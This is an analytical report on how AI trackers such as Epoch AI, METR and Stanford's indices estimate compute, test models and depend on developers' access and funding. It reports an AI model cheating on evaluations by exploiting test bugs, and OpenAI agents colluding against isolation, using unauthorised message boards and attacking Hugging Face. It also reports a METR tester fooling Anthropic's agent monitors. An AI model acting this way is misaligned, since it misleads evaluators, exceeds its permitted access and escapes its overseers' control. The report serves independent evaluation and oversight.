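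The two rankings may both be right, because notability depends partly on fame, while a looser test based on size would include many competent models that few people have heard of. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to have used more than 10^23 operations in training, and considered only 156 of them notable. The panel can properly claim only that Epoch AI's staff had found more notable American models than Chinese ones by April 2026. That count doesn't show which country produces more large models, or better ones, since it gives a minor release the same weight as the most capable model of the year.

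### The 500 clusters somebody knew about

The panel's other headline comparison between countries concerns computing clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together. In the body of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the "500 largest-known" clusters in 2025, China 15% and everyone else 10%. In the executive summary, the panel omits the qualifier "known" and calls them "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers".

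The missing word matters because the list leaves out most of the world's capacity. Pilz and his co-authors estimated that their list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, so the American clusters on it make up between 8% and 15% of the world total. Epoch AI, which publishes the list, says it covers just over 500 clusters, so the "top 500" are nearly all the clusters the researchers could find.

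A sample of 10–20% could still give accurate national shares if the missing clusters resembled the known ones. That is doubtful, because American cloud companies can impress customers and investors by announcing new clusters, while Chinese companies that obtained American chips despite export controls have a strong reason to keep theirs secret. The American share may well be large, since American companies buy most of the chips, but chip sales are better evidence of that than the cluster list.

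### Estimating the size of a training run

Some trackers need figures that nobody has published. The most important is training compute, which the EU's AI Act already uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks, with a threshold of 10^25 operations (FLOP). When a developer doesn't report a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it in three ways.

If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can count the operations. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

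training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta disclosed both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Meta may have used the same formula, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and anyone applying the formula to them must count only the active parameters, or the estimate will be several times too high. The formula also leaves out later training unless somebody adds it separately. A bigger problem is that the companies with the largest models have stopped publishing the inputs. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training length for several of their most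 resource-intensive models. In the AI Index's charts, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI rightly warns probably understates the real growth.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Time that chips spend waiting for data and for one another lowers it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

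Outsiders often know the number of chips better than the other inputs. Even if they know it exactly, a utilisation of 30% to 45% and a run of 60 to 120 days give a threefold range for training compute, from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The number format can add to the uncertainty, because an H100's peak speed doubles if the company trains in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

For an older model, Epoch AI shows both methods side by side. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the first method. Meta also reported using 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the second method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The results differ by about 9%, and would match if the chips had run at 43.5% utilisation.

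Such close agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound when the inputs are good. But Meta supplied the inputs for both methods, so comparing the results can't show whether Meta told the truth. Few developers disclose as much as Meta did. Of the 3,731 models in its database, Epoch AI has the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and this kind of utilisation figure for 2%. For most models, anyone using the second method has to assume at least one of these figures.

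How much a threefold error matters depends on the question. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so being wrong by a factor of three is equivalent to misdating a model by about eight months. Errors of that size don't obscure a ten-year trend, but they could overturn a ranking of two rival companies' latest models or a finding that a particular model falls just under the EU's threshold.

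When neither method is possible, Epoch AI can compare a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known and infer a similar figure, according to Stanford HAI. This works to the extent that developers get similar results from similar amounts of computing, which they don't always do. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. An estimate of its training compute based on those scores would be far too high.

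Estimates of this kind are also circular when researchers use them to study how strongly capability depends on computing power, which governments want to know partly because computing power is easier to regulate. If Epoch AI inferred a model's compute from its test scores, the model will fall on the trend line because the trend line was used to produce the estimate. The relationship would look tighter than it is, and a company that had found a more efficient way to train would appear to have used more computing power than it did. Epoch AI's database records how each model's compute was estimated, so researchers can leave out the models whose figures came from benchmarks.

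Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 38% of the models it tracks (1,429 of 3,731), which include obscure models as well as notable ones. Of the 70 notable base models it counted for 2023, 44 had a figure and 26 (37%) did not. (Base models exclude later versions built on the same training run.) The share whose developers disclosed no figure must be at least that high, since some of the 44 figures are estimates. Stanford HAI notes, without giving a percentage, that American developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years, so the finding that American models use more than Chinese ones "cannot be fully substantiated".

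### Which companies use the most computing power

A lab's published models account for only some of its computing, because it also runs experiments and serves users. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the total computing power that five American developers use, whether they own or rent the chips. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two.

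| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | OpenAI's statement of its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's estimated chips, and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical power |
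| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's estimated chips, and an estimate of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 | Known data centres, mainly two in Memphis |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have stated its capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires knowing which chips they power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI bought each year resembled Nvidia's sales, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for installation. The mix matters because Nvidia's newer GB200 delivers about 76% more computing per watt than the H100. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all 1.9 gigawatts went to H100s, and 2.3 million if it all went to GB200s.

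It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computers or the whole site, including the cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance, partly because the second would imply a "surprisingly low" number of chips. It assigns a range to each of these uncertainties, draws values from the ranges many times, and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. The 90% range therefore reflects the staff's judgements rather than a record of how often earlier estimates were right. In Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the staff acknowledge "some guesswork" in setting the ranges.

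Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's computing power from the company's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI divides a yearly rate of spending by the hourly rent of a chip to find how many chips the money could hire, and estimates 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. That is close to the 1.74 million estimated from electrical power. The agreement gives both estimates some support because the methods rest on different measurements, although both begin with information from inside OpenAI. The estimates are also slightly less independent than they look, since Epoch AI rejected one reading of the power figure partly because it gave an unexpectedly low result.

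The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. The main input is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI was seeking money from investors and describing a competitor, and Epoch AI accounts for the possible bias with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, but by the memo's figure Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI. At the prices OpenAI seems to have paid, $6.8 billion would pay for roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

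Physical evidence supports the higher estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. An Amazon site in Mississippi, which probably also serves Anthropic, adds the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. Together the two sites nearly reach the 0.7 million, and Anthropic also rents large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. Its chips may be cheaper than OpenAI's, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year.

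Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in 2025, but "probably behind" would be safer because the intervals for the two companies overlap between 1.25 and 1.72 million. The overlap somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since the Anthropic estimate uses the mix of Nvidia chips from the OpenAI estimate, and an error there would move both in the same direction. However, the memo came from OpenAI, which had an interest in making the gap look wide.

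Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this computing in Anthropic's total but mostly leaves it out of OpenAI's, following each company's accounting. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%. Four months earlier, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had put the likely increase at about 25% and the upper limit at 50%.

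The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest, even though both belong to listed companies that publish detailed accounts, because those accounts cover the parent company as a whole. According to Epoch AI, Google had around four million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's models for customers, and some of the rest is used to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Outsiders can estimate Google's total from chip sales, but more sales data would not show how Google divides the chips among its departments.

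SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it mostly used two data centres of its own, which outsiders can observe. Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits, so this estimate depends much less on what the company discloses. In 2026 the company agreed to rent Anthropic all of one site and part of the other. Satellite images can't show whose models are running in a data centre, so the next estimate will depend more on what the companies reveal about their contracts.

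For an international assessment, the largest gap is China. Epoch AI would like to include the leading Chinese developers but has started with American ones, whose industry its staff know better. In its related estimates of who owns the world's chips, Epoch AI treats Chinese buyers of Huawei's chips as a single group, and its *Methodology* for those estimates does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. So the most careful data on computing power can't yet support the comparison that the UN panel drew from the cluster list.

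### Have later disclosures tested the estimates?

A proper test of an outside estimate needs a company figure published after the estimate was made. Such cases are rare, because a company that withholds a number has little reason to publish it later. The closest case is OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 506,000 H100-equivalents based on reported spending alone and 384,000 based on the power that OpenAI disclosed. If the power figure is the better guide, an estimate from spending alone would have been about a third too high. The intervals overlap, so this isn't a failure, but it gives some idea of the error to expect.

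Spending is the main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by that December Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of an H100. At that price, the money would have rented about 209,000 H100-equivalents for all 8,760 hours of a year. The estimate for 2025 is based on electrical power instead. Together, the two estimates imply that Anthropic's computing power grew almost sixfold in a year when its spending grew 2.7-fold. Some of that growth may be real, but some may come from the change of method, so a stocktake shouldn't quote it as a growth rate.

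Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026, which allowed a looser check. If half of Anthropic's supposed 1.4 gigawatts went to Trainium2, Anthropic would have been using about 58% of those chips, a plausible share for Amazon's biggest outside customer. Epoch AI would have known that something was wrong if the result had been above 100%, but checks like this can't distinguish 1.0 gigawatts from 1.4.

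Small disclosures would improve these estimates. OpenAI could explain in one sentence what its 1.9 gigawatts referred to. Google could publish DeepMind's share of its chips to the nearest ten percentage points, which would reveal little to a competitor. If the estimate of four million H100-equivalents for all of Google is about right, this would narrow the range for DeepMind from 1.5 million to about 0.4 million.

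## Who pays outside testers and who gives them access

Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power a company uses, but they can measure what a model does if they can run it. The developer usually supplies the model, sometimes with free computing and a contract about what the tester may publish.

The developer's control over outside testing depends on the kind of access testers need. Anyone can test a released model by buying the same service as other customers, or by downloading it if it is open-weight. Before release, testers need the developer's permission. To investigate what models do inside the company, they also need its records and help from its staff.

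METR, the research group whose measurements of AI agents the UN panel cites, has worked in all three ways. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, including every report on an American model. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR has also measured other released models without writing a full report.

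### What METR needs to measure a model

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that an AI agent would complete half the time, where the length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled people to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

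probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log t − a))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers that METR chooses to fit the agent's successes and failures. The probability is 50% when b × log t equals a, and METR reports that value of t. For GPT-5, METR originally reported about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them.

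A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but they still pass through the computers of whoever runs the model. For open-weight models, METR looks for a hosting company that retains no data. When the developer runs its own model, METR has to trust the developer not to keep the tasks.

METR publishes a result once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It doesn't promise to cover every important model, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a result. The highest point on the chart may therefore not be the most capable model at the time.

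The terms are stricter before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public summary. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

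The measurement went badly because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the tasks forbade. The measured result depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
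| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because its own measure had failed, it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

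### Six days inside OpenAI

METR got much deeper access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. No test of a public model could have established this, because OpenAI held all the evidence, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

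Two of the investigators work for METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. On the last visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent.

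OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. In practice it covered an even shorter period, since almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July, but the outsiders investigated neither.

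METR took no payment for this work, following its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

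Some of the limits came more from the size of the incident. Nobody could read so many long transcripts in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". According to readers' comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, these were mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the rest, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore couldn't test whether it would behave differently under other conditions, which would have been the most direct way to find out why it acted as it did.

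A LessWrong commenter argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decides whether to invite the same people again. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the second point. They knew their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

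Some evidence suggests that a tester can criticise a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic did not withdraw METR's access. METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in October and November. This doesn't prove much about other companies, but it is evidence against the view that METR can publish only what the companies giving it access like.

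The August report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI handled the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day that the investigators released their 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

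### When the developer owns the test

OpenAI paid for and owns the questions in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark behind one of the UN panel's headline figures. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had supported the work, but not that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions.

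That became widely known in early 2025. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reported that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules to keep the questions secret, but that nobody had actively told them about OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to all of the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement, but did not prevent it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

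According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a verbal promise. Even if OpenAI kept this one, a developer with the answers could still gain an advantage, for example by testing several versions of a model on the benchmark and releasing the one that does best.

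Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements. It can test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else. Other research groups therefore can't repeat the test unless OpenAI agrees.

OpenAI's access to the answers is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 19% to 88% in the UN panel's report if models from other companies, which lacked that access, also improved. An assessor could check this by redrawing the trend without OpenAI's models. The access matters more when comparing OpenAI with its rivals, because a few percentage points can decide who is ahead.

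The 50 problems with secret solutions offer a second check. If OpenAI's models did much worse on them than on the other 250, that would suggest the company had used the answers. But with only 50 problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points for a model that scores 88% overall, so this check would miss a modest advantage. OpenAI also has these 50 questions, so keeping the solutions secret gives less protection as models and hired mathematicians get better at solving them.

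Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. If the audit finds faulty problems and Epoch AI removes them, every model's score could change, including the 88%. An assessor comparing old and new scores would need to know whether they come from the same set of problems.

### Who funds the trackers

Epoch AI publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The listed amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. A single grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. These sums exclude smaller gifts, paid projects and a Schmidt Sciences grant of unlisted amount, so Coefficient Giving's true share is somewhat lower. Still, if Coefficient Giving stopped giving, Epoch AI would need to replace most of its donation income.

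Epoch AI also works for companies that it measures. Besides OpenAI, it lists collaborations with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, along with investment firms, the EU's AI Office and a British government department. When choosing partners, it looks for "full editorial independence" over anything publishable. It also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares, arguing that any gains would give it more resources in the situations where its work matters most. Epoch AI discloses these shares and holds them as part of a diversified portfolio, but its estimates about AI chips would be easier to trust if it didn't own shares in chip companies.

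METR accepts no money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably have paid for the $400,000 of credits in the OpenAI investigation itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

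METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. The page where METR names its supporters doesn't give individual amounts, so readers can't tell whether it depends on one donor as heavily as Epoch AI does. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both organisations, which have also built benchmarks together. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who has written for Epoch AI, is now on METR's staff.

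Stanford University's backing may protect the AI Index from the loss of any one donor, but not from the loss of Epoch AI's database.

| Series | What would remain if its producer closed | What a successor would lack |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Past results, raw data and analysis code | The private tasks, and METR's agreements with developers |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores | Past scores | The problems, unless OpenAI agreed to share them |
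| Epoch AI's list of notable models | Past entries and the written entry rules | Staff who find new models and judge borderline cases |
| The AI Index's count by country | Past editions | New entries, if Epoch AI had closed |

Copies on other websites wouldn't help much. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it would get no new ones if METR stopped. Another group couldn't simply continue the series with the tasks METR has released, which make up about 15% of the total according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most models get similar horizons with or without these public tasks, but the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40% without them. The best protection would be for METR to leave its private tasks with another organisation that could take over the series, such as a government institute.

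### A new method changes old results

A series can also break while its producer is doing well. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its tests from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to new software. The models hadn't changed, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

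Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 under the old method, compared with every 131 days under the new one, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but says they probably represent a slightly different range of difficulty. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

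The UN panel's statement that horizons double every four to seven months covers both numbers, since 131 days is a little over four months and 165 days is between five and six. To report a single rate, a stocktake would have to fix the method and the starting year in advance. When the method changed, the stocktake would need results from both versions for the same models to join the two series.

METR did this for 14 of the 33 models it had tested with the old method. Of the other 19, some were too weak to affect the trend, some were very old and would have needed different software, and some were no longer available to the public. METR ran the new tasks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, before the company retired them.

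### How testers lose access

Companies retire models for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running old systems that few customers want. They can also withdraw one suddenly, as OpenAI did with the internal model from the Hugging Face attack. There was a reasonable case for withdrawing it because it had just done something dangerous, but this also removed the best way to study what had gone wrong.

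Contracts also limit testers with early access to unreleased models, who can use them only on agreed terms and may be unable to publish some findings. Governments could also cut off access by ordering a company to withdraw a model or stop serving users in other countries. A foreign institute could then lose access in the middle of a test, even if it had an excellent relationship with the developer. International assessors are particularly exposed to this risk because they need testers in several countries.

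Testers are much less likely to lose access to open-weight models, because a developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Someone could still run DeepSeek-R1 on new tasks in ten years. For closed models, a stocktake could ask developers to keep retired versions available to a few named testers, or at least to give notice before retiring a model so that testers can finish their measurements.

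### Models that never leave the company

Some models never become available outside the company that built them, and these may never appear on METR's chart because METR publishes time horizons once a model is public. In one intermediate case, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, although Anthropic had offered the preview only to selected organisations.

METR negotiated access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. It also received private information about how the companies used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR carried out another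 exercise between August and October.

This design suits a stocktake better than pre-release testing does, because assessors can repeat it on fixed dates whether or not a company is about to launch a product. Its coverage still depends on who agrees to take part. None of the four companies was Chinese, so the exercise couldn't support a comparison between countries.

METR has also placed people inside companies to test their defences. A staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the tester almost immediately if they had also covered the tester's notes and planning, which suggests that current models would find it much harder to evade them. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI.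 Testers could not have learned this from a public model, because customers never see the monitoring software.

Companies reasonably worry that secrets may leak if they let more outsiders in. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its access to unreleased models, its relationships with companies and its funding. Such rules make companies more willing to share, but they also make it harder for the public to know what a tester has seen.

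### Government testers and a right of entry

A government institute doesn't need donors, and it may be better able than a charity to protect secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute already supports independent testing indirectly by helping to fund METR and by developing Inspect, the free software METR now uses for its tests. But unless a law gives an institute the right to demand access, it needs the developer's permission, as METR does, and it may also have to consider whether its government wants good relations with the company.

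METR's proposals for 2026 mostly rely on cooperation. It wants developers to work with it on regular assessments of their internal incidents, their monitoring and how much AI is speeding up their research. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it also wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them.

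One of the critics on LessWrong would go further and give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies refuse. The main advantage is that the company under investigation would no longer choose the dates and the questions. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could have traced the agents' behaviour back to May and asked whether OpenAI's safeguards had failed. They would still have needed OpenAI to preserve the model, so companies would also have to be required to keep the evidence.

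## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and disclosures that were withdrawn

Outside testers can run a model, but they can't measure its developer's electricity use or count its users, so an assessor relies on whatever figures the company chooses to publish. A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies only on how much they disclose. A company earns the point for carbon emissions by publishing the number, however high it is.

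### From 100 questions to a score

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about whether a company has disclosed a particular fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, contains 34 questions about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about what happens after release.

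The team asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their main model, and seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents themselves. They also had an AI agent repeat the search. On average it found something they had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed something they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check everything. (The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic was one of the six companies.)

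Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent each company its draft score. Companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much staff time a company spends on the index.

Wan and colleagues also give a company a point if it says it lacks the information and names the firm that has it, so a point doesn't always mean the company disclosed a figure. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100% on usage data, yet it says it lacks information from its customers about how much they use its models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so an assessor would find few usage figures even among the top scorers.

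### The scores, and the topics companies avoid

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score any company has received. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest that year, with 14 each. The best-known developers ranged from Alibaba at 26 to Anthropic at 46.

Companies earned 69% of the available points both on how they release models and on their rules for users. They earned 15% on the size and make-up of their training data, 25% on usage, 26% on computing and 29% on the model's impact. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run took. Ten of the 13 companies published nothing about the environmental impact of building their models, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

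No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The article by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the 2025 edition under a later date, so an assessor should not count it as a new data point. The delay doesn't necessarily mean the index has ended, because 19 months passed between the second and third editions.

### How much of the fall is real?

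*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), leads with a 17-point fall since 2024. But in 2025 the team scored a different set of companies, asked different questions and received fewer reports than in 2024.

Nine companies have scores for both years. AI21 Labs has a range because Stanford CRFM says only that the company's score fell by less than ten points.

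| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | AI21 Labs |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
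| Average | 54.4 to 55.3 | 49.2 | −5.2 to −6.1 | |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with their overall average.)

The same nine companies therefore fell by five to six points, about a third of the headline drop. Most of the rest came from adding four companies that the team hadn't scored before: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5 and lowered the overall average by 8.5 points. The remaining three points or so were lost because five developers that had averaged more than 60 in 2024 left the index. The team had good reason to add the new companies, since an index without xAI or any Chinese developer would miss much of the industry, but the drop they caused doesn't mean that the industry became more secretive than it was the year before.

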